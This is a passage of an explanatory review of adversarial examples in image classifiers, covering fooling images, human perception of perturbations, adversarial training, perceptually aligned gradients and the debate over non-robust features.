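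That is probably right about what it takes to fool a network, but the patterns are still related to the labels. The evolved "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "starfish" has orange against blue. Many images repeat one element, and when Nguyen and his co-authors deleted some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly. Some images also transfer between networks. AlexNet gave 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet the same label as GoogLeNet did, far more than expected by chance with 1,000 classes.

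The researchers added a class for fooling images, retrained the network and evolved new fooling images against it. On MNIST, 15 rounds of retraining gave no lasting protection. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence of new fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures, made with the same kind of formula as the fooling images, into the fooling class, so it had partly learned to detect the drawing style.

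### Can people guess the network's label?

Fooling images may contain features that people can recognise too, such as the stitching on the baseball. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told participants that a machine had labelled some pictures and asked them to guess its answers. In the simplest experiment, participants saw one of 48 evolved images with AlexNet's label and a random alternative. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time.

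For most of their other experiments, Zhou and Firestone reported how many participants did better than chance, which was usually between 80% and 90%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this makes weak agreement look strong. With 48 images and 48 possible labels, a participant who matched the network twice counted as agreeing with it. By their calculation, the same method would put agreement at about 45% for people wearing blindfolds. They recalculated the average agreement in each experiment:

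| Images | Choice | Agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns | Network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns | Network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns | 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Evolved static | 8 images | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 9 other digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with an altered patch | Network's label or a random one | 73.5% | 50% |
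| Altered 3D objects | Network's label or a random one | 59.6% | 50% |

Agreement is always above chance, but often only slightly. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that participants were ruling out labels by colour or rough shape. One image contains a glowing orange curve, which AlexNet labels "volcano". "Volcano" is an easy guess against random alternatives, so the researchers offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" instead. Over ten images, agreement was 49.8% with random alternatives and 28.5% with alternatives chosen this way, compared with 25% for guessing.

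They chose those alternatives by eye to suit each image, which was bound to lower agreement. Still, all of the alternatives were among AlexNet's 1,000 classes, and it assigned more than 99% confidence to its own answer. The features that people notice narrow the options to a group of classes, but they are enough for the network to pick one class with near certainty. In another experiment, the researchers generated new static-like images for AlexNet and an 18-layer ResNet, and participants did no better than chance.

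Zhou and Firestone point out that people can say a cloud looks like a dog without believing it is one, while a classifier has to choose a label. This is a fair objection to treating a network's label as a belief about what is in the picture, but it doesn't explain the network's extreme confidence in that label.

### Small changes that affect people

Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see the gibbon in the panda photograph, and suggested that this might be due to the limits of eyesight rather than a difference in how people and networks recognise objects. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, looked for an effect too weak for people to notice. They made two copies of a photograph, for example of an omelette, and altered one to push networks towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants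 could look for as long as they liked, then had to choose which copy was more like a cat or, in other trials with the same pair, more like a truck.

When the attack changed brightness by at most 2 levels out of 255, people chose the predicted copy 52% of the time. This effect, measured in 389 participants, is tiny but statistically reliable, and it grew with larger changes. Because the answers depended on the question, participants can't simply have been picking the sharper or less distorted copy. A network that the researchers hadn't used to make the images chose the predicted copy 85.3% of the time. People and networks therefore share some sensitivity to these patterns, but in people the visible object almost completely outweighs them.

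The patterns become easier to see when amplified. In an experiment in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), participants saw only the amplified changes to each photograph. For one version of a repeated gradient attack, they identified the original photograph's class from 20 options 80.7% of the time. Such changes evidently contain traces of the object they are meant to hide, even if they look like noise at normal strength.

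*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that common attacks sometimes change what people see in an image, fooling them as well as the network. The original label is then no longer a fair standard for that image, so a network's measured error may include answers that aren't mistakes.

Reznik and colleagues tested whether networks that resist small changes to images also sort them into classes as people do. They used an image generator and an evolutionary search to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust networks confidently disagreed. For example, one network answered "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four networks tested agreed with individual participants between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of the other participants matched an individual's choice at least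 85% of the time.

The average agreement over the four networks had to be about 50%, because whichever label a person chose, one network in the pair matched it and the other did not. The experiment could only have shown that some of the four agreed with people more often than others, and none did. Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, give a fairer comparison. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The search had selected pictures that robust networks disagree on, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary photographs.

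## Adversarially trained networks and the images they produce

The four robust networks that Reznik and colleagues used to make their pictures had all been through adversarial training. Goodfellow and his co-authors had trained networks on one-step adversarial examples in 2015. Two years later, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the goal more precisely, as a minimum over the weights of a maximum over perturbations:

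```
min over weights θ of
    average over photographs x with labels y of
        max over changes δ within the budget of
            loss(θ, x + δ, y)
```

The maximum is an attack, which searches for the change to each photograph that raises the loss most. The minimum is ordinary training on the attacked photographs instead of the originals. If the loss on the attacked photographs came close to zero, no change within the budget could alter the labels the network gives the originals.

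### One training step

Each step deals with a small batch of photographs:

```
1. Start at a random point x′ within the budget around each photograph x.
2. With the weights fixed, take several PGD steps that raise loss(x′, y).
3. With x′ fixed, calculate how loss(x′, y) changes with each weight.
4. Change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.
```

Tanay and Griffin's two-pixel classifier, from the previous section, shows the effect. It checked whether x₁ + 10x₂ exceeded 0.5, although only x₁ differed between the classes. With a budget of 0.1 per pixel, the attack changes the image (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.1), which scores 1.1, and (1, 0) to (0.9, −0.1), which scores −0.1. Both scores are now on the wrong side of the threshold by 0.6, so the two images count equally in the weight update. Training on the first image lowers both weights in proportion to 0.1. Training on the second raises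 the weight on x₁ in proportion to 0.9 and lowers the weight on x₂ in proportion to 0.1. With a suitable step size, one step changes the weights from (1, 10) to (1.8, 9.8), and further steps keep shrinking the weight on x₂. Ordinary training would hardly change that weight, because x₂ is almost 0 in the unaltered images.

Step 3 holds the worst perturbation fixed, although it changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions if the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for a network with ReLUs, but in practice the loss on attacked images fell steadily.

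PGD might also have been too weak to find the worst perturbations. Mądry and his co-authors ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The peaks it reached were far apart but had nearly equal losses, so the researchers conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any gradient-based attack. Later results mostly fit this conjecture. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack tends to be only about one percentage point higher than under AutoAttack.

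Networks trained on one-step examples with a large perturbation budget learned to handle those examples but had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained on PGD examples sometimes gave every image the same label, though they could learn the task with ordinary training.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a wide ResNet on images altered by seven PGD steps of 2 brightness levels each, with no pixel value changing by more than 8 levels out of 255. The trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, 56.1% after a one-step attack and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD. With normal training, the same design reached 95.2% on unaltered images.

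### Gradients that follow outlines

Adversarial training also changed what the input gradient looks like. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) displayed the gradient of the loss for ordinary and robust networks, only rescaling it and clipping extreme values. It looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for robust networks the large values followed edges and other features of the object. Tsipras and colleagues called these experiments exploratory, and the evidence consists of example pictures.

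They then attacked both kinds of network with budgets much larger than those used in training. On a simplified ImageNet with a few broad classes, such as dogs and birds, they trained one robust network with an L2 budget of 1 and used a budget of 40 for the attack. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, these budgets change each value by about 0.7 and 26 brightness levels respectively. The ordinary network's adversarial examples looked like noisy copies of the original, while those made for robust networks often looked like members of another class.

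Tests on people support this impression. *Adversarial Robustness Limits* cites experiments by Gaziv and colleagues in which perturbations fooled people more easily if they were made by attacking a robust network.

### Pictures without smoothing or a generator

If the gradient of a robust network already points towards recognisable features, activation maximisation may not need the constraints earlier researchers developed. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) tested this with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. For each class, they fitted a multivariate normal distribution to shrunken photographs and sampled a blurry starting image from it. They then took 60 gradient steps towards the class, staying within an L2 distance of 40 from the starting image. They used no smoothing, jitter or image generator, and the results were varied and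 recognisable, although the network's accuracy on ImageNet was only 45%.

Two standard measures of image quality gave conflicting results for these pictures. The Inception Score is high when another classifier gives the images confident and varied labels. The robust network's pictures scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, and 332 for real photographs. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of a network's activations on synthetic and real images, and a lower score is better. The robust network's pictures scored 36.0, much worse than BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and her co-authors point out that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which transfer between networks and so probably inflate the Inception Score. The starting images also contain some of each class's typical colours and layout, so not everything in the pictures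 comes from the network.

The same method could fill in missing parts of photographs, turn horses into zebras and turn sketches into realistic animals. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) later used the gradients of a robust classifier to steer a diffusion model.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) studied the last layer before the classifier in a robust ResNet-50. They started from noise or random photographs and adjusted each image for 200 steps to maximise a single unit. Each unit produced the same recognisable concept from different starting points, and the test photographs that activated it most also contained that concept. One unit added stripes to whatever was in the photograph. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the image often still resembled the starting point or showed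 patterns that were hard to make out.

In another experiment, they tried to recover an image from its activations in this layer, a process called inversion. If R(x) is the list of activations, the method starts from an image x₁ and looks for the change δ that brings it closest to a target image x₂:

```
minimise   ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂   over δ
```

Suppose x₁ shows a dog and x₂ a crab. With an ordinary network, the altered image x₁ + δ had nearly the same activations as the crab but usually still looked like the dog, whereas with a robust network it looked like the crab. The robust network also gave this result when the starting image was pure noise and when the target was a kind of object outside the training classes. When Engstrom and his co-authors limited the size of δ, the ordinary network's activations could match the target's closely even though the image had barely changed, but the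 robust network's could do so only when the limit was far above the one used in its training.

The experiment shows that very different images can produce similar activations in an ordinary network's last layer, and that adversarial training greatly reduces this. The next section describes a study that used such inversions to edit a training set.

### Why robust training makes gradients legible

Tsipras and colleagues argue that small perturbations don't affect people, so a network trained to ignore them has to rely on features more like those people use. The two-pixel classifier illustrates part of this. Before adversarial training, its gradient is (1, 10), which points mostly along x₂, a direction in which the images never vary. As training shrinks the weight on x₂, the gradient turns towards (1, 0), the direction from one class to the other.

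The effect doesn't depend on PGD training. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) also reports it with randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by combining its predictions for many noisy copies of an image.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) measured the legibility of gradients instead of judging it by eye. It compared each network's gradients with an independent estimate of the direction in which an image becomes more probable. The similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then fell. The paper proposes that gradients are legible when a network is more robust to changes that lead away from realistic images than to changes that lead to other realistic images. By this account, a network equally robust to both kinds of change is too robust to have the most legible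 gradients. On small ImageNet pictures, the most robust networks also lost accuracy.

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse. They trained networks only on unaltered images, but added a penalty that depends on the angle between the gradient of each class's score and a target direction. One kind of target pointed from the training image to a single arbitrary photograph of the class. Another, which came from a diffusion model, was the direction that makes the image more typical of the class. The table gives the percentage accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack as the attack.

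| Training | Unaltered | L2 attack, ε = 0.5 | L∞ attack, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradients towards one photograph per class | 79.5 | 46.6 | 13.5 |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 |
| Adversarial training, L∞ | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 |

Training the gradients produced substantial robustness without any adversarial examples, and a heavier penalty made the networks both more legible and more robust. It isn't clear that legibility itself improves robustness. Using a single arbitrary photograph as the target gave most of the gain against L2 attacks, even though such a photograph is a poor guide to what people associate with a class. Perhaps any target that steers the gradient away from noise and towards real images would help. Ganz and colleagues also judged legibility by eye.

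### Legible but not necessarily faithful

Engstrom and colleagues argue that visualisations of robust networks are more faithful than earlier ones. With a robust network, the constraint is applied during training, so the picture depends only on the network. This answers the objection that some details may come from an image generator instead of the unit. But adversarial training produces a different network, and a clear picture of a unit in the robust network is no evidence about the ordinary one. The ordinary network's noisy gradient is also exact, and it shows that faint, scattered changes alter the loss, which is why adversarial examples work.

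A clear image can also mislead viewers about the robust network itself. Geirhos's theorem shows that, for any network, the image that maximises a unit doesn't determine how the unit responds to ordinary photographs. In the 2023 human experiment, natural exemplars still helped participants more than the robust ResNet-50's synthesised images did.

Reznik and colleagues describe earlier experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that used images designed to make two networks disagree. When one network was robust and the other was not, people tended to agree with the robust one. When both were robust, people often couldn't recognise anything in the images, so robust networks can also give confident labels to meaningless images.

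The pictures can still reveal mistakes. Santurkar and colleagues trained one robust network, with an L∞ budget, only to tell horses from zebras. When they used it to turn zebras into horses, the results suggested that it associated "horse" with blue sky. Changing the sky in real photographs could test this hypothesis.

### The cost in accuracy and computation

The robust ResNet-50 in Engstrom's study correctly classified 57.9% of unaltered ImageNet photographs, compared with 76.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Under a PGD attack with an L2 budget of 3, the robust network's accuracy was 35.2% and the ordinary network's was 0.1%. Spread evenly, that budget would change each pixel value by about two brightness levels.

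Tsipras and colleagues proved that such a trade-off can be unavoidable. In their invented dataset, one feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time, while many other features are each only very weakly connected with the label. Suppose there are 10,000 of these weak features, with an average of 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other, and a standard deviation of 1. Their mean has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06 towards the other class reverses the sign of the mean for nearly every example, while hardly affecting the ±1 feature. They proved that any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy on this dataset has at most 19% accuracy under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both. The proof does not establish whether photographs resemble this dataset,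 and adversarial training sometimes improved ordinary accuracy when there were very few training images.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the published accuracy of robust networks with that of normally trained ones. On ImageNet, 30 robust networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than normally trained networks of the same design. The average gap was 7.9 points for the 41 CIFAR-10 networks with an exact match and an L∞ budget. The ImageNet figure probably understates the gap, because the normally trained networks used their designs' original training recipes, and newer recipes give higher accuracy.

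Training also takes much longer because each attack step needs a forward and backward pass through the network. On CIFAR-10, *Adversarial Robustness Limits* reports that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as a normal one. On ImageNet, *Generalist++* (2025) used three attack steps instead of ten to save computation. Faster methods exist, but networks trained with them can suddenly lose their robustness during training, which is called catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports a safeguard that prevented this in all four CIFAR-10 runs. The resulting 18-layer ResNets averaged 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the only method that did better in the comparison needed several times as much computation.

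### Robust accuracy in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack and other strong attacks. The best CIFAR-10 accuracy in Bunzel's survey of the leaderboard, published in July 2026, was 75.3%. All the networks in the survey date from 2024 or earlier, so progress seems to have slowed, though researchers may just have stopped submitting entries. For ImageNet, the table shows the two strongest networks that Reznik and colleagues tested. The accuracies come from a sample of 1,000 photographs and could easily be off by a couple of percentage points.

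| Network | Images and L∞ budget | Unaltered (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 (convolutional) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8 | 60.1 |
| Swin-L (transformer) | ImageNet, 4/255 | 79.7 | 62.3 |

People classify attacked images more accurately than networks do. *Adversarial Robustness Limits* showed people CIFAR-10 images that had fooled its own best network, which had 74% accuracy under attack. From their answers, it estimated that people would classify about 90% of all the attacked images correctly, and that most of the rest no longer fitted their original labels. The best convolutional network is therefore about 15 points behind people. The human study was small, and the comparison favours people, because the attack used the network's gradients and nobody can calculate gradients for a person.

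Larger networks and more data are unlikely to close this gap soon. The 74% network trained on 300 million synthetic images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The same study extrapolated from smaller networks and estimated that matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors then in use. An extrapolation this large can't be precise, but it suggests further progress will need better methods.

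These scores also apply only to the stated budget. In Ganz and colleagues' experiments, doubling the L∞ budget to 16/255 cut the accuracy of the adversarially trained ResNet from 37.6% to 8.0%. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark that tested 16 networks with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. In the worst case, the networks were less accurate than random guessing.

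## Training on images that look mislabelled

In the inversion experiments in the previous section, two images that looked completely different could produce closely matching activations in an ordinary network. Largely the same group at MIT then used such images as training data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that photographs contain patterns that predict the label well but that people don't notice. They also argued that a small perturbation can reverse these patterns, which they called non-robust features. An ordinary network learns them because they help it classify ordinary photographs, and an attacker can then fool it by changing them.

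### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions are for two classes, with a label y of +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the dataset.

```
useful:            average of  y × f(x)  is at least ρ,  for some ρ > 0
robustly useful:   average of  (lowest y × f(x + δ) over all δ within the budget)
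                   is at least γ,  for some γ > 0
```

The product y × f(x) is positive when the sign of the feature f(x) matches the label y. For a useful, non-robust feature, the average of this product is clearly positive on unmodified images but negative when an attacker perturbs each image to make the product as low as possible. The attacker can therefore make the feature indicate the wrong class.

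The invented dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, described in the previous section, contains both kinds. The average of its 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so the scaling rule divides it by √(0.03² + 0.01²), or about 0.032. The table compares this scaled average with the dataset's one strong feature when an attacker can shift every feature by 0.06.

| Feature | Sign matches label | Average of y × f | Same, under attack |
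|---|---|---|---|
| One weak feature | 51.2% | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Average of all 10,000 | 99.9% | 0.95 | −0.95 |
| Strong feature | 95% | 0.90 | 0.84 |

The average of the weak features is the best predictor on unaltered data and the worst under attack, but ordinary training optimises only for accuracy on unaltered data.

### Two edited training sets

Nobody can list the features of real photographs this way, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to separate them. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked a second training image at random and adjusted it for 1,000 steps, until the two images produced nearly the same activations in the last layer before the classifier of a robust ResNet-50. They gave the adjusted image the first image's label, and these labelled images form the robustified dataset. Because the second image was picked at random, whatever remained of it should not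 help to predict the label, so the new images should contain mainly the features that the robust network uses.

As a control, they built another set in the same way with an ordinary ResNet-50. These images mostly still looked like the randomly chosen second image, so their labels seemed wrong. They then trained new networks on each set, without using any attacks, and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test images.

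| Training | Unaltered (%) | L2 attack, ε = 0.25 (%) | L2 attack, ε = 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Ordinary, robustified dataset | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary, control dataset | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

A network trained on the robustified dataset, without any attacks, was far more robust than one trained on the original images, but much less robust than an adversarially trained one. Networks with other architectures showed the same pattern, so the edited images did not merely encode the weights of the network used to make them.

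The 87.7% from the control dataset is surprising for images that look mislabelled, but some of them may have contained visible traces of the labelled class, because the procedure set no limit on how much each image could change.

### Every cat labelled "deer"

In a stricter experiment, Ilyas and colleagues limited how much each image could change. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they chose a target class and used 100 steps of PGD to make an ordinary network give the image that label. The L2 limit was 0.5, which would change each value by about 2 brightness levels out of 255 if spread evenly. They stored the altered image with the target class as its label. In one version, they drew the target at random from all the classes. In the other, they always used the next class on CIFAR-10's list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every dog "frog". They repeated this on a simplified ImageNet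 of nine broad classes, with an L2 limit of 3.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy (%) | Simplified ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, random target | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed, next class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The test images were unaltered and correctly labelled. A person who learned the classes from the next-class set would call every cat a deer and score 0%, while guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. A network could learn to recognise real deer from that set only through the faint perturbations added to cat images to get them classified as "deer", so similar patterns must also occur in photographs of deer.

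The same thing happens in the invented dataset. Suppose an attacker takes every example with y = +1, lowers its weak features by 0.06 and labels it −1, and does the reverse for the other class. The average of the weak features agrees with the new labels as well as it did with the old ones, but the strong feature now agrees with them only 5% of the time. A classifier trained on these examples gives the average a positive weight and the strong feature a negative one. The negative weight hurts accuracy on the original data, although the positive weight helps, and this may be why accuracy was lower with next-class labels than with random ones.

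Further checks support this reading. When Ilyas and colleagues also shifted each test label to the next class, the network trained on the next-class set matched only 16.2% of the shifted labels, so it had relied more on the perturbations than on the visible objects. They then made the perturbations by attacking a robust network, which perturbations within a budget of 0.5 seldom fool. A network trained on those images matched 65.5% of the shifted labels and 5.8% of the true ones. On a newly collected set of CIFAR-10-style test images, the network trained on the random set scored 55% and the one trained on the next-class set scored 44%.

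These results are evidence against explanations in which adversarial examples exploit only accidents of training. In Tanay and Griffin's two-pixel example, the attack changes a pixel that never varies in real images. A network trained on such adversarial examples would learn to rely on that pixel, which would not help it classify a test set.

Non-robust features could also explain transfer, since networks trained on similar photographs would learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on a next-class set made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned the most from this set were also the ones that, when trained normally, were most often fooled by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five designs is a small sample, but the results could easily have contradicted the explanation.

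The random-target result is weaker evidence than the next-class one. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. After random relabelling, its average is 0 among images labelled "cat" and among those labelled "dog". An attack that shifts it by 0.1 towards the new label makes these averages 0.1 and −0.1, which is enough for a network to learn from. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested for this by training a linear classifier on only ten robust features. It scored 23.5% after training on the random-target set, well above chance, and 6.8% after training on the next-class set. The true figure for the random-target set could be higher, because a deep network could use robust features that a linear classifier can't.

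*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on five collections of small medical scans and tissue images, using random targets and an L∞ budget of 4/255. The retrained networks did better than chance on all five. On tissue images, for example, accuracy averaged over the classes was 59.2%, compared with 11% for guessing. Leakage may also account for some of this accuracy. The networks had almost no resistance to attack, with an accuracy of at most 0.04% under AutoAttack.

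Mouton and colleagues also tested ordinary disturbances such as blur, noise and changes in contrast. On the tissue images, the accuracy of a normally trained network fell from 88.6% to 24.9%, whereas that of an adversarially trained one fell from 76.1% to 45.8%. The adversarially trained network did better under these disturbances on four of the five collections, so relying on non-robust features seems to make a network more vulnerable to ordinary disturbances as well as to attacks.

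### What legible pictures leave out

If ordinary networks use patterns that people can't recognise, a picture of what a network has learned ought to contain some of them. Most of the constraints used in feature visualisation remove such patterns. Ilyas and colleagues therefore argue that these constraints hide features that matter to the network, citing the 2017 article *Feature Visualization* as an example. They conclude that no explanation of an ordinary network can be both faithful and meaningful to people, and that making a network legible requires changing how it is trained.

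They worked out what such a change does in a simple case. Two classes have centres at μ and −μ and the same spread. The best linear classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance. If μ = (1, 0.3) and the variances are 1 and 0.01, the weights are (1, 30). The second feature gets most of the weight because it is small but very reliable. They proved that, for small L2 budgets and in a slightly simplified version of the problem, adversarial training learns the same means but replaces each variance σ² with

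```
σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4)
```

where λ gets smaller as the budget grows. With λ = 10, the variances become about 1.19 and 0.14, and the weights become (0.84, 2.2). The gradient now points more nearly along the line between the two centres, which is (1, 0.3). This is a possible reason why robust networks have more legible gradients. It also means that the classifier makes less use of a reliable feature.

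The experiments don't fully support the argument about visualisation. They show that a network can learn from non-robust features alone and that an ordinary network responds to them, but they don't measure how much any one unit depends on such features when it responds to an ordinary photograph. If smoothing removes a faint pattern from a visualisation of fur, the unit may still respond to fur, in which case the visualisation is incomplete rather than wrong.

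### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the study, with replies from the MIT group. The introduction, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), reports that two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but reproduced the result independently. No attempt to reproduce the experiments failed.

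Nakkiran (2019) made the most direct challenge in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, changing the attack so that it would fool one network and no others. Each step lowered the attacked network's loss for the target class and ten similar networks' loss for the true class. Nakkiran then tested the resulting images on a newly trained network and repeated the next-class experiment with them. All figures are percentages.

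| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools attacked network | Transfers to new network | Retrained: true labels | Retrained: next-class labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

The new attack almost always fooled the network it targeted, but networks retrained on its images learned only to give the visible objects their wrong labels. Some adversarial examples therefore contain no useful features of the class the network mistakes them for. Nakkiran's view is that whether adversarial examples are bugs or features depends on how the attacker searches for them.

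The MIT group accepted this result in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). They said they had never meant that adversarial examples can't be bugs, or that the dataset is their only cause. They meant that non-robust features would still be a problem if the bugs were removed. They added that Nakkiran's examples don't transfer between models, and that models trained on them don't learn to classify normal images, as they would expect if transfer comes from shared features. This is a fair reply, although the original study's title suggests the stronger claim.

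They also replied that the perturbations influenced networks trained on their next-class set more than the visible objects did, by 43.7% to 16.2%. This reply is less secure, because the visible objects had more influence, by 40.4% to 23.7%, in Nakkiran's replication with PGD and an L∞ budget of 8/255. Networks can evidently learn from non-robust features when robust ones indicate a different class, but which kind has more influence depends on the attack.

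Nakkiran also built a dataset that should have no non-robust features. Its images are all black or all white (−1 or +1) with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 was still robust after a single pass through the data, but once it had been trained to fit 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image. The likely cause is that fitting the wrong labels forces the network's output to change steeply between similar images.

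Another problem is that the definition counts the sum x₁ + 10x₂ from Tanay and Griffin's example as a useful, non-robust feature, although the useful part, x₁, is robust and the fragile part, x₂, is useless. Goh called such features contaminated in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019). Engstrom and colleagues agree that the definition allows contaminated features, but reply that these can't explain the next-class result, because the attack would change only x₂ and the retrained network would learn to associate x₁ with the wrong class.

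### Learning from another network's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unperturbed. He trained a ResNet-18 briefly on CIFAR-10, used it to relabel the training images, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these images with the wrong labels scored 49.7% on the test set. In another experiment, he used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing as digits. A second network, trained only on the clothing with these labels, recognised 91% of real digits.

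Wallace concluded that the labels carry information about the first network, and that training on them partly copies it, a process known as distillation. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the second network copies the first network's features, but replied that the copy would be useless if those features were useless. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse in a field "frog", and the second network can learn the true association between frogs and green backgrounds from this mistake. Engstrom and colleagues also pointed out that the labels on Nakkiran's images matched the attacked network's answers, yet training on those images taught the new network nothing useful.

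Wallace's experiments show that good accuracy after training on wrong labels doesn't establish that the features are invisible to people, since a green background is easy to see. The next-class experiment avoids this problem because an image's new label depends only on its original class. A horse gets the same new label whether it stands in a field or on a beach, so the useful information has to come from the perturbation.

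### Features that depend on the kind of training

All the networks so far learned from labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried three kinds of training that don't use them. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar activations to two altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. They applied each method to the robustified and control datasets, then used labels to train a linear classifier on the resulting activations.

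Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by what the same method achieved with the original CIFAR-10 images. The lowest ratio for any kind of training was 0.79 with the robustified dataset and 0.31 with the control dataset. Contrastive learning reached 0.43 with the control dataset. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for training with labels and are not truly useful.

This conclusion depends on a stricter meaning of "useful". Ilyas and his co-authors call a feature useful if it predicts the label, but Li and her co-authors also require it to help under every kind of training. In the control dataset, the most visible object in each image is unrelated to the image's label. A training method that never uses labels does little to make a network learn a faint pattern instead of that object, even if the pattern predicts the label perfectly.

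Their results on transfer are harder to dismiss. Adversarial examples transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when they shared a design. If the photographs alone determined which fragile patterns a network learns, the kind of training should matter less.

### Sorting adversarial examples with an ensemble

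Nakkiran's experiment showed that both kinds of adversarial example exist, but not how often an ordinary attack produces each. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) estimated this using four extra networks with the same design and training as the attacked one, but different random starting weights. These networks should also respond to a perturbation that changes features of the data, but should hardly respond to one that exploits a quirk of the attacked network, which the researchers call an adversarial bug.

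The measure averages the four networks' probabilities for the original image and for the altered one, then calculates the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two averages. This distance is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The researchers divide it by the average distance between unaltered images of the two classes involved:

```
score = distance(original, altered) / average distance between the two classes
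```

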